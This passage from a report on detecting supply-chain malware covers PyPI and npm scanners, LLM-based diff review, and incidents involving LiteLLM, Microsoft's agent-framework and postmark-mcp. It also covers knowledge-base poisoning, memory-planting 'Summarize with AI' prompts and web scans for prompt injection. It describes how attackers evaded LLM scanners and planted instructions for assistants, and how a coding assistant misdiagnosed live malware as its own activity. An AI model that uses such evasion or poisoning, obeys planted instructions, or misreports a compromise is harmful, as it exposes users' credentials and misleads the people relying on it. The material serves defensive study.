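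Other trials report equal or higher precision. *PyFEX* (2026) describes a scanner that analyses records of a package's execution. In 90 days on PyPI it flagged 222 packages, of which 212 were malicious (95%). The system in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) flagged 233, of which 219 were malicious (94%). The four-month trial in *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) was less successful. PyPI confirmed 19 of the 32 packages reported to it (59%). The other 13 communicated over the network in ways common to both malware and legitimate software.

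High precision doesn't show how much malware a scanner missed, as with the MalSkills scan of skill marketplaces. Gao and colleagues don't report how many malicious packages MalGuard missed in the live stream. MalGuard's false-positive rate was about 0.05%. At that rate, the detector built by Montaruli and colleagues missed 139 of 216 malicious releases, though MalGuard may have missed a smaller or larger share.

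Even the 139 is a minimum, because Montaruli and colleagues counted misses by checking public lists of malicious packages, which leave out any that nobody has discovered. The PyFEX researchers made a similar comparison with packages that PyPI had quarantined, which means it had blocked their installation while it investigated. Their scanner had passed some of these as harmless, particularly tools that guess passwords and the like by brute force.

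### Why detectors lose accuracy

At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector built by Montaruli and colleagues caught 95% of malware in a standard test collection but only 69% in an 80-day trial on PyPI. Adding packages from that trial to the training data raised detection in a later 37-day trial from 71% to 83%. In the laboratory, rewriting malicious code to evade detection without changing what it did cut the detection rate from 95% to 24%. Training on rewritten examples raised it to 87%, but this made little difference on PyPI, where most of the malware the researchers detected used none of these rewriting techniques.

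Guo and colleagues compared npm detectors on the 6,420 malicious releases and 7,288 popular harmless packages. Precision ranged from 50% to nearly 100%, and the share of malware caught from 44% to 99%. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their results:

| Detector | Method | Malware caught | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags sensitive functions | 99% | 86% | 50% |
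| GuardDog | Rules and data flow | 90% | 2.5% | 97% |
| GENIE | Strict data-flow rules | 46% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| SAP, decision tree | Machine learning | 66% | 0.07% | 99.9% |
| SocketAI | Language model | 44% | 0.7% | 98% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with known examples | 94% | 1.5% | 98% |

Packj flags any package that uses certain functions, so it flags nearly all the malware but also most of the harmless packages. One GENIE rule requires at least three kinds of system information to flow to the same web connection, so it misses malware that steals only one kind.

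IntelGuard had the best overall score, but nearly half of the test packages were malicious. If only one release in 425 were malicious, as on PyPI, the same error rates would give a precision of about 13%. Actual precision might be higher, because popular packages tend to cause more false alarms than ordinary ones.

GuardDog's result may also be too favourable. To confirm that packages were malicious, the reviewers checked code that GuardDog and another scanner had flagged, so they could have discarded malware that both scanners missed. GuardDog did much worse on PyPI packages in the test by Montaruli and colleagues, detecting only 7% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate.

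Some detectors did much worse on newer malware. SAP's decision tree caught 87% of malicious npm releases from 2021 but 39% of those from 2023. The detection rate of Cerebro, which uses a small language model trained on sequences of function calls, fell from 77% for malware from 2022 to 27% for malware from 2024–25.

Guo and colleagues found that malware had become simpler rather than better disguised. The average number of sensitive calls per package fell from 12.5 in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023, and encoded text became rarer. SAP had learned to associate encoded text with malware, so it missed malicious packages that ran one plain shell command. Guo and colleagues call this "concept convergence" because malicious packages had come to resemble harmless ones.

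Gao and colleagues found a similar decline on PyPI. They trained several models on packages from 2021 and 2022. One of them, an XGBoost model, caught 80% of malware from those years but 53% from 2024. Regular retraining should help, but it requires a steady supply of newly identified malware.

Guo and colleagues attribute GuardDog's recovery after a dip to rule updates. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they ran the same version on packages from every year.

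### What language models add

A language model can assess whether a package's behaviour fits its stated purpose, but the results depend heavily on the model's input. SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini in the npm study, yet IntelGuard caught more than twice as much malware. SocketAI has the model judge the code and then challenge its own conclusions, which often led it to abandon correct ones. IntelGuard first retrieves similar examples of known malware from a collection based on more than 8,000 security reports. If those reports cover some of the test packages, IntelGuard's score overstates how well it would detect new attacks.

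Toda and Mori (2026), in *CHASE*, gave language models tools to investigate a package. One model plans the work and directs two others. The first decodes hidden text and can run pieces of code in a sandbox, and the second downloads files that the package refers to and looks up suspicious addresses. In one example, CHASE decoded a hidden command, extracted a download link from it and looked up the link, which seven security vendors had flagged.

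Toda and Mori tested CHASE on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless PyPI packages. On the first attempt, it caught 98.4% of the malicious packages and timed out on the rest. It wrongly flagged two (0.08%) of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished analyzing. On the same packages, MalGuard caught 92% of malware, and GuardDog caught 85% while flagging 8% of harmless packages. One package that MalGuard missed hid its harmful code in encoded text and wrote it to a new file only when run.

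The harmless packages in this test amount to about one day of PyPI uploads. With only two false positives, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%, which would mean anything from one false alarm every four days to seven a day. Both false positives were in code that was insecure but not malicious.

The malicious packages came from a public collection, so the web and security databases that CHASE consults may already have had information about them. Those sources may have nothing on a package uploaded a minute ago. A typical analysis also takes 4.5 minutes, and Toda and Mori suggest using CHASE only on packages that a faster scanner has flagged.

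### Comparing a release with the previous one

Most registry malware arrives in new packages, and hijacked releases of trusted ones are rare. Wyss, Tassio and colleagues could find only 46 distinct malicious updates from past attacks for *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, while the study by Guo and colleagues included thousands of malicious releases. A scanner's detection rate on a registry therefore shows little about how well it detects hijacked releases, which are the main danger for a company that installs only established packages.

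A scanner can compare a package's new release with the previous one so that it doesn't have to judge old code again, but ordinary updates also change a lot. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) describes an early detector of this kind that flagged 539 of 2,288 updates, or 24%.

RogueOne (Sofaer, David and colleagues, 2024) looks for suspicious changes in how data moves through a package. When Wyss and colleagues re-tested it, RogueOne caught 39 of 46 malicious updates, missed five and failed to finish analysing two. It also flagged 6.7% of the ordinary updates it could analyse.

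Wyss and colleagues' own method gives the changes to a language model:

1. A program rewrites both versions in a standard form, so that renamed variables and new comments don't count as changes.
2. It removes code that appears in both versions and lists the remaining differences. This cuts the amount of text by 95% on average compared with the whole package.
3. A language model reads the differences and says whether the update is malicious, and a small classifier turns its answer into a verdict.

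With GPT-4o, the method caught all 46 malicious updates and all 163 malicious copies of well-known packages, and flagged 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates (0.4%). The 163 copies add little evidence because they all ran similar cryptocurrency miners and seem to come from one campaign. The model's training data may also have included reports of some of the 46 attacks. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, scanning all of npm's roughly 22,000 daily updates would produce about 90 false alarms a day. For the 1,000 most depended-on packages, the method flagged only one update.

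Wyss and colleagues then spent almost three months monitoring npm packages with more than 100,000 weekly downloads. Of 29,880 updates, they analysed the 7,661 that changed code or scripts and were short enough for GPT-4o to read. The model flagged seven, or about one every 12 days. Three were false alarms, and the other four were versions of a tool for downloading videos from social media, whose code was entirely obfuscated but not clearly malicious. This trial has no detection rate either, because none of the updates was a confirmed attack.

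An attacker who knew about the method could evade it. Wyss and colleagues got malicious updates past GPT-4o by spreading the harmful code through a large update and mildly disguising it. Hidden text telling the model to label the update harmless didn't work, because all three models they tested treated such text as a sign of malice.

In the axios attack, the attacker left the library's own code alone and added a dependency on a new, malicious package. The live trial's filter would probably have skipped such a release because no code or scripts had changed. Wyss and colleagues expected to catch a malicious dependency when it was itself updated, but a new package has too few downloads to be on their list.

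*How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026) describes a program that gives a language model the differences between successive releases of the 15,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm. Three days after Desimone built the program, it flagged a hijacked axios release. It had raised no false alarms until then, but a few days are too short to measure its false-positive rate. Desimone calls the program a proof of concept.

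Scanning new packages can also help catch hijacked releases of existing ones. The hijacked axios releases added a malicious dependency. According to the security company TrendAI, automated scanners flagged this dependency six minutes after its publication, 16 minutes before the first hijacked release appeared. A monitor that checked newly added dependencies against such alarms could have flagged that release without analysing axios's own code.

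## How real compromises of AI packages and tools were found

Incident reports can show how a hijacked release comes to light, which the live trials on established packages can't do because they included no confirmed attacks. The reports record what somebody noticed, how long it took and what the attacker had gained by then. Most come from the victims or from companies that sell detection software, and neither group has much reason to count false alarms.

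### LiteLLM and the frozen laptop

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. At 10:58, an engineer's laptop downloaded 1.82.8 while the Cursor code editor was starting a little-used MCP server. The program that launches such servers automatically downloads their dependencies, and this server depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version, so it got the newest. Another of the engineer's projects restricted the version and kept an older, clean copy.

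FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the engineer's conversation with an AI assistant over the following hour. The laptop had almost stopped responding, and a list of running programs showed about 11,000 Python processes, all executing encoded text. The engineer's own account, FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, adds that Cursor had asked for network access just as the laptop froze. The engineer photographed the screen and forced the laptop to shut down at 11:09.

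A mistake in the malware caused the freeze. The malware had installed a start-up hook, a small file whose instructions Python runs every time it starts, even if no program uses LiteLLM. The hook launched a second copy of Python to do the stealing. That copy ran the hook too and launched a third, and so on until the laptop was overloaded. Without the mistake, the theft would have used only a little processor time, and the engineer would probably not have noticed it.

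The assistant, Claude Code, first concluded that the encoded commands were "not malware" because coding tools, itself included, pass Python code around in this form. It attributed the runaway processes to one of its own sessions, and later to a Cursor update. These explanations were plausible because encoded commands really were normal on that laptop. The monitoring program Falco had made the opposite mistake when King and colleagues tested it, treating a coding agent's ordinary work as an attack.

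The engineer did not believe the explanation and kept asking. At 11:40, a search of the installed packages found the encoded text in LiteLLM's start-up hook. The assistant then also found that LiteLLM's public code repository had no tag (the label marking a release's code) for either version, which anyone could have checked from the moment of upload. The engineer confirmed the finding with a fresh download in an isolated environment and emailed PyPI at 11:58.

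PyPI's *Incident Report* puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, which fits the time of that email. Quarantine followed 1 hour 12 minutes later, for a total of 2 hours 32 minutes after rounding. By then, users had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were taking whichever version was latest.

If those downloads came at a steady rate, about 56,000 of them happened after PyPI had received its first report. At that rate, a quarantine after 22 minutes would have limited the total to about 17,000. A scanner later took 22 minutes to flag a different package.

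Other accounts give different times. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages were live for about 40 minutes. That can't be right for 1.82.8, because the engineer downloaded it from PyPI 66 minutes after its upload. A follow-up analysis by FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, a period that also ends before the first report. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the quarantine at 13:38, nearly half an hour later than PyPI's figures imply. PyPI's figures are the best available, since it runs the registry and holds the upload and download records.

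The malware collected passwords, access keys and cloud logins, and tried to send them to models.litellm.cloud, a domain unrelated to the LiteLLM project despite its name. The engineer's company reported little damage to itself. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) wrote in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The download count is a poor measure of the number of victims, because one company's automated builds can download the same package many times a day.

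Someone also tried to suppress the warning. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the project owner's account closed the public discussion of the malware as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. Anyone relying on the project's page for news of a compromise could easily have been misled.

### Telnyx, and what quarantine waits for

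The attacker had obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems. Dholakia and Jaff believe a compromised copy of Trivy ran inside LiteLLM's build system and read the credentials there. The build system had not set Trivy to a specific version either, so it could install a compromised release automatically, as LiteLLM's users could.

PyPI traces malicious releases of telnyx, another popular package, to the same source. The first report came 1 hour 45 minutes after upload, and the quarantine followed 1 hour 57 minutes later. The total of 3 hours 42 minutes was over an hour longer than for LiteLLM, even though the quarantine was automatic. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted reporters, and its system quarantines a project without waiting for an administrator once the combined weight of the reports is high enough.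 PyPI doesn't say what the reporters noticed in telnyx, how many people downloaded it or why the process took longer.

Requiring several reports before quarantining a package slows the response, but acting on a single scanner's report would interrupt many builds each time that scanner was wrong about a package as popular as LiteLLM, which gets roughly 1,700 installs a minute. Most scanners in the registry trials were often wrong.

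### The oddities in Microsoft's agent-framework

On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026), by SafeDep, a company that sells automated scanning, reports that such scanning found both versions. Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC, and SafeDep flagged it 22 minutes later. The attacker published 1.26.2 at 21:08, after PyPI had stopped offering the first version, and SafeDep flagged the second within four minutes.

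The releases were unusual in several ways:

- Every release from 1.20.0 to 1.26.0 had come as two files, a ready-to-install package and an archive of the source code. The malicious versions had no source archive.
- The installable file for 1.26.1 was 10,402 bytes, 56% larger than the one before.
- It contained a start-up hook of the kind used against LiteLLM.
- PyPI listed a second maintainer for the project, whose account somebody had created that same day.

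*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report from the cloud security company Wiz, gives two more signs that version 1.26.1 was not genuine. Microsoft's repository had no tag for it. It also still depended on the previous version of the framework's core package, whereas genuine releases appear together with a matching core version.

Each of these can have an innocent cause, but together they would be hard to explain innocently. A maintainer in a hurry may forget the source archive, and start-up hooks exist so that Python can find a package's code. SafeDep's scanner based its verdict on the file's contents, which included the hook, the code that collected credentials and the address they were sent to. The company added the new maintainer account to its report only the next day.

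On 18 November, that account could still publish to agent-framework and five related projects, four of which install along with agent-framework. None of the five had released anything since the account appeared, so a scanner that reads only new files had nothing to examine. Someone watching the list of maintainers could have raised an alarm before any further release.

PyPI lets a project attach an attestation, a signed statement of how a release was built. If a project always supplies one, a release without it stands out. The malicious versions of agent-framework had no attestation, but that was normal for this package. The genuine 1.26.0 had none either, so users had no cryptographic way to tell Microsoft's uploads from the attacker's.

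The malware avoided the runaway processes that had exposed the LiteLLM compromise, and it gave developers no slowdown or error to investigate. It set a marker before starting its work, and any further copy of Python that found the marker skipped the hook. It then separated from the program the user had started, so that program ran without delay. Applications also kept working because the malicious versions still installed the genuine core, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026).

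In the second version, the attacker moved the malicious code to files with new names. As Read warns, a search for the first version's file names would have missed it. The address that received the stolen data stayed the same, so a signature based on it would still have worked. The attacker could have changed the address too, but doing without some kind of start-up hook would have been harder, because the hook made the malware run even if nobody used the package.

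The losses seem to have been small. Both versions were removed about 45 minutes after the first upload, according to timings relayed by KBY Technologies, or 55 minutes according to Wiz. At the package's usual rate of about 41,000 downloads a week, there would be about 180 downloads in 45 minutes. The attacker also sent the stolen data to a free service for testing web requests, which limits how much it stores. Wiz confirmed that the service captured at most 50 transmissions, though any of them could contain working credentials. Five days later, Microsoft had still not explained how the attacker was able to publish the versions.

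Another Microsoft package, durabletask, had shown one of the same signs in May. StepSecurity reported that an attacker uploaded three malicious versions within 35 minutes, and that none had a matching tag, release or build record in Microsoft's repository. This makes three separate attacks in 2026 with a missing tag. A missing tag is easy to check for, but the check's usefulness depends on how many legitimate projects publish without tags, and none of these reports includes that number.

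### A malicious release with a valid signature

LiteLLM tightened its release process after the March compromise, but an attacker compromised it again in October. Checking for a missing tag or signature would not have detected the second attack, because LiteLLM's own pipeline, in its words, "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. The provenance was accurate but did not expose the attack, because the attacker controlled the source of the release.

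Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a key that the company accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter an internal system that ran AI agents, and took from there a token with full control of the company's code repositories. Over the next 11 days the attacker:

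1. ran jobs in internal repositories that extracted more tokens, including those of two engineers
2. tried to redirect the release process to a malicious repository, and failed to get the change approved
3. used the owner's token to switch off the restriction and made the change anyway
4. started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

These steps left traces in access logs, and disabling a protection on the release repository is an obvious event to set an alarm for. Jensen and Wang believe the attacker used separate tokens for the last step to avoid standing out in the audit logs. Normally a release also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to release bug fixes faster, so an approval that would previously have been unusual was now normal.

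The package itself still showed signs of tampering. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the source archive with the public code. The release's tag pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0. The archive matched a later state of the code except for five edited files and a missing folder. Four of the five edits were harmless and also appeared in earlier genuine releases, so an alarm for any mismatch would have flagged those releases too. The fifth edit added one line that copied three extra files into the installable package, and Python loaded two of them every time it started.

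The release went out at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI's copy was frozen at 13:23. Copies in a separate registry for ready-made software images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people with access to it. A user who checked only PyPI after 13:23 might have thought the danger was over.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's estimate that the compromised package was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by then. Removing the package after less than two hours stopped new infections, but the attacker could still use credentials already stolen until their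 owners replaced them.

### Tools that change after users adopt them

The developer of postmark-mcp owned the package from the start, unlike in the LiteLLM and Microsoft cases, where an outsider took over the package. Postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through the mail service Postmark. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* describes it as a copy of a genuine project with one added line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer.

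Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* reports that 15 versions of the package appeared legitimate before version 1.0.16 added the line that copied emails. The developer used a real name and had other, legitimate projects. A user who vetted an earlier version when adopting the package would have found nothing wrong.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the fifteen clean versions before it all appeared within two days. A monitor that judges a package's reputation should probably use its age rather than its number of versions.

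The security company Koi says that its scanner flagged postmark-mcp when version 1.0.16 changed the package's behaviour. Wyss and colleagues tested this kind of comparison with the previous release on npm, and a one-line change in a copied project is a favourable case for it. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) dates public disclosure to 26 September, nine days after the malicious release, though Koi may have flagged the package before then.

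Koi estimated from download counts that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails may have been exposed, so the true number could be well outside that range. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but copies already installed kept sending emails to the developer until each user removed them. Quarantining a package doesn't stop installed copies either.

The evidence of the hidden copying was the extra recipient, which an operator could find in the mail logs. Monitoring where the tool connected would probably not have exposed it, because the tool's job was to pass emails to Postmark and the hidden copies went through the same service as the originals. Zenity, another security company, reported cloned skills with the same general pattern in August 2026, so the problem extends beyond packages.

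### Unexpected outbound traffic

Outbound traffic exposed the March 2025 compromise of tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for GitHub's automated build service that listed which files had changed. More than 23,000 code repositories used it. An attacker altered it to download a script, search the build machine's memory for passwords and keys, and print them in the build log.

Some of the affected projects ran Harden-Runner, a program that records which addresses a build job contacts and compares them with the job's earlier runs. On 14 March it flagged a connection to a GitHub site for sharing snippets of text, which the jobs had not contacted before. This connection fetched the attacker's script, which wrote secrets to the job's log, where anyone could read them if the project was public. Because the script did not send the secrets to another address, Harden-Runner would have had no new connection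 to flag if the add-on had contained the whole script.

A build job suits this kind of monitoring because it does nearly the same thing every time, whereas an agent that browses the web contacts new addresses all day. Programs such as the retailer's returns counter, which should connect to one database and perhaps one or two outside services, fall between the two.

For such a program, a list of permitted addresses would have blocked the transmissions in both LiteLLM attacks and the attack on agent-framework, because all three sent stolen data to addresses the software had no reason to contact. But the October LiteLLM malware also checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of its next server, and a connection to GitHub does not stand out on a developer's machine. An alarm that reports a connection without blocking it may also come too late, as in ShieldNet's tests.

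### What a waiting period buys

Operators can wait until a release is a few days old before installing it, which gives other people's monitoring time to detect a compromise. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives three days as an example. The installer picks the latest version that is at least that old.

An operator who waited three days before installing new releases would have skipped the hijacked versions. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after 2 hours 32 minutes in March and telnyx after 3 hours 42 minutes, and the other malicious releases were gone from PyPI sooner. Three days might not have been enough for postmark-mcp, since disclosure took nine days.

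PyPI recommends setting the wait for the whole machine rather than for each project, which matters for agents. The engineer whose laptop froze never ran a command to install LiteLLM. An editor started a tool server that brought in the package, so a rule set in the engineer's own project would not have applied.

The main drawback of waiting is that fixes arrive later. If a release fixes a flaw attackers are already using, a three-day wait gives them three more days. PyPI therefore advises pairing the wait with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities and lets security updates through at once. Two widely used update programs, Dependabot and Renovate, already make this exception by default. The exception needs better evidence than the release's own description, or an attacker could skip the wait by calling malware a security fix.

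Waiting before installing a new release also doesn't detect malicious code by itself. The March attack was discovered because someone installed the package six minutes after its upload and their laptop happened to freeze. If every user waited three days, there would be no early victims to notice an attack, and discovery would depend on scanners and on people who examine releases without putting them to real use. The agent-framework case suggests that this can work for fairly crude malware. Malicious code that stays inactive for a week, or that the scanners miss, would still reach everyone when the wait ended.

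Waiting also doesn't help when an old version changes. In the tj-actions attack, the attacker moved existing version tags to point to malicious code, so users who had chosen a version months earlier received it without any new release. PyPI advises developers to refer to such add-ons by a fingerprint of the exact code, which an attacker can't redirect. Lock files do much the same for packages by storing a checksum of each one. They stop unplanned changes, but the operator still has to decide when to accept a new version, and waiting is useful then.

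After the March attack, LiteLLM's founders said they would pin the versions of the tools in their build system and wait before upgrading them. This addresses how they were compromised through Trivy, but not the key they left active in May.

### The attacks that nobody found

The table gives the time from the malicious release to detection and to removal. The sign listed for the October LiteLLM attack comes from Singh's analysis and may not be what first alerted the company.

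| Incident | Sign | Noticed by | Detected after | Removed after | Known or estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tj-actions, March 2025 | New outbound connection | Harden-Runner | Same day | About a day | Secrets in public build logs |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Changed behaviour in a new version | Koi's scanner | At most 9 days | Date unclear | 3,000–15,000 emails |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Frozen laptop | An engineer | 1h 19m | 2h 32m | Over 119,000 downloads |
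| Telnyx, 2026 | Not stated | PyPI's reporters | 1h 45m | 3h 42m | No figure |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Start-up files absent from the public code | LiteLLM's staff | Under 1h 20m | 1h 43m on PyPI | About 49,000 downloads |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | Start-up hook and code that collected credentials | SafeDep's scanner | 22m, then 4m | About 45m for both | At most 50 transmissions captured |

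These detection times are probably shorter than is typical. The table includes only attacks that somebody discovered, and quick discoveries are the most likely to be in it. A malicious release that has gone unnoticed for a year is missing. Popular packages are also over-represented, because a package with thousands of users is more likely to have one who runs a scanner or whose laptop freezes. The same malware could go unnoticed for much longer in a tool server with 40 users.

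The March attack shows how much detection can depend on luck. Without its mistake, the LiteLLM malware would have carried out the same theft from the same machines. A scanner might have caught it that afternoon, or it might have gone unnoticed for weeks. By November, a different attacker had written similar malware without the mistake.

The signs have the same bias, because investigators listed the oddities in agent-framework after they knew the release was malicious. Nobody has reported how many harmless releases that week also lacked a source archive, grew by half or added a start-up hook. Without that count, the incidents show that these signs can accompany an attack, but not how many false alarms an operator would get by watching for them.

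## Evidence of poisoned data in deployed systems

Investigators could reconstruct the package attacks because public registries record when each release appeared and what it contained. Company knowledge bases are private, and a false page in one doesn't cause an obvious malfunction, such as a frozen laptop, that would alert someone. No published study appears to give a miss rate or a false-positive rate for a detector running on a production knowledge base. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mainly one security company's description of an alert, and searches through emails, web pages and code repositories for text aimed at AI systems.

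### Unusual writers and unusual changes

An operator can look for tampering without reading the documents by checking the cloud service's audit logs, which record which account changed a knowledge base and when. Suppose a dozen people normally edit the retailer's wiki, a few pages at a time. It would be unusual for a warehouse account that has never edited anything to change the returns policy, or for one account to replace 400 pages in an hour.

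The number of changes is probably the weaker of these two signals. PoisonedRAG plants only five passages per question and CorruptRAG only one. A routine import can change thousands of documents at once, so an alarm for large changes would mostly flag imports.

Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AI Knowledge Base Modification* documents an alert that is raised when a staff account or program that doesn't normally work with knowledge bases modifies one. The security company's software identifies the accounts and programs that normally do from 30 days of Amazon or Google cloud audit logs. This is a simple form of anomaly monitoring, since it needs no list of bad accounts or suspicious phrases.

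The alert has "Low" severity, or "Medium" if the change also adds a new type of data source. The low rating makes sense because a first edit by a new employee, or by a colleague covering for someone on holiday, would also trigger the alert. The documentation advises the investigator to check the identity and the recent additions, so a person still has to judge whether the new text is true.

The alert can detect an unusual writer, but not false content that arrives through a normal channel. It would miss a false returns page written by a regular wiki editor, or by an attacker using that editor's stolen login. If a program copies supplier emails into the retailer's knowledge base every night, the alert would also miss a poisoned email from a supplier, because the log would correctly show the usual program as the writer.

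### Checking where a document came from

Access logs show who put a document into the knowledge base, but not who wrote it or whether anyone altered it on the way. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, describes a defence for government agencies that checks this. The first version of the design relies mainly on two checks:

1. When a document arrives, the system verifies its cryptographic signature, which shows who issued the document and whether it has changed since. It rejects unsigned and forged documents.
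2. It compares the new document with those already in the knowledge base. It flags documents that contradict an authoritative source, give a very different figure or make a claim that no other document supports.

Patil tested the design on 500 passages and 200 questions from Natural Questions, with five kinds of attacker. These are the attack success rates for three of them:

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Full design |
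|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who can sign documents | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Insider who also knows the defence and plants supporting documents | 11% | 11% | 0% |

Signatures alone did not stop insiders, because an insider's false document carries a valid signature. Comparing documents with others stopped all five kinds of attack even without signatures, so the test doesn't show what signatures add. The attacks were weak, succeeding at most 13% of the time with no defence. RAGShield flagged no harmless documents, but the test was small enough that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2%. Patil acknowledges that most government documents don't have signatures yet.

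The first version did worst against an insider who edited documents already in the knowledge base. Patil replaced 20 of them with copies in which a single number had changed, for example from 1788 to 1789. RAGShield detected none of these edits because its second check treated existing documents as the baseline and examined only new ones. The attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. For the same reason, protection weakened when the knowledge base contained poisoned documents from the start. With 10% of the documents poisoned, attacks succeeded 13% of the time.

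Patil suggests storing a fingerprint of every document and requiring approval for any change. This would expose a secret edit, but not one made by an employee authorized to approve it.

Detectors that use embeddings don't solve this problem either, because changing a number barely moves a document's embedding. When Patil changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, the cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.9998. Patil's explanation starts from embeddings that average the vectors of a text's n tokens. If an edit changes t of those tokens, then

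shift in the embedding ≤ (t / n) × B

where B is the largest change in any one token's vector. In a 200-token passage with one changed token, the embedding moves by at most 1/200 of B, and B doesn't grow with the difference between the numbers. The proof treats the other tokens' vectors as fixed, although in a language model each one depends on its neighbours. Patil's measurements are therefore better evidence than the proof. Across 174 altered passages and two embedding models, a detector that flagged shifts of 0.05 or more would have caught none.

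A later version of RAGShield therefore extracts each figure along with what it refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single filer, and checks the figure against other sources. It also flags changes that fall outside the usual schedule of government updates. On 2,742 passages from US tax publications, it stopped all 430 attacks, including edits to existing documents.

An attacker could still evade the later version by writing "$15.5K" or spelling the number out, because the program that extracts figures didn't recognise either. Its false-positive rate of zero also means little, because Patil measured it on 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no government figures, which left the program with nothing to compare. A fairer test would use genuine updates, such as a new tax allowance that contradicts every older page. The schedule helps with tax allowances, which change at predictable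 times, but not with a retailer's returns policy, which can change on any day.

### Instructions planted in assistants' memories

The clearest field evidence about memory comes from Microsoft (2026), which reported in February that companies were trying to plant advertising in AI assistants' memories. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Like the laboratory attacks on memory, these prompts were meant to influence later conversations.

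Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one was a security vendor. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools, including an npm package that supplies ready-made buttons.

The discovery seems to have come from people reviewing links, not from an anomaly alarm. An alarm that flags unusual writers would have had little to detect, because the instruction reaches the assistant as a request from its own user.

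Microsoft recommends that other organisations search for known patterns. Its sample query looks for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted", "future" or "cite". The query would also flag a harmless link that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to cite its sources. It would miss an instruction to prefer a certain shop "from now on", which Microsoft's advice to users lists as a warning sign.

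The 50 prompts can't provide a base rate, because Microsoft doesn't say how many links its researchers reviewed. It also doesn't say how many people clicked the buttons or how many memories changed. It notes that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours previously reported in Copilot, its own assistant.

### Scans for text aimed at AI systems

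Researchers have run larger searches for instructions planted on public websites. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, and Google, in an April 2026 post, both searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The security company Forcepoint describes cases it found on live sites in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined GitHub, where AI agents now read bug reports and comments that anyone with an account can write.

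| Scan | Material | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | 3,963 known phrases, then validation partly by hand | 12,075 planted instructions among 27,860 matches |
| Google | Monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion pages | Known phrases, then a language model, then human review | No counts; malicious cases up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 |
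| Forcepoint | Live websites | Known phrases | 10 verified cases |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub bug reports, code proposals and comments | Hidden text, then two language models, then human review | 2,281 texts aimed at AI, 43 of them attacks |

The 32% rise Google reported could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google describes most of the attempts it saw as unsophisticated, and many as pranks or experiments by individual website owners.

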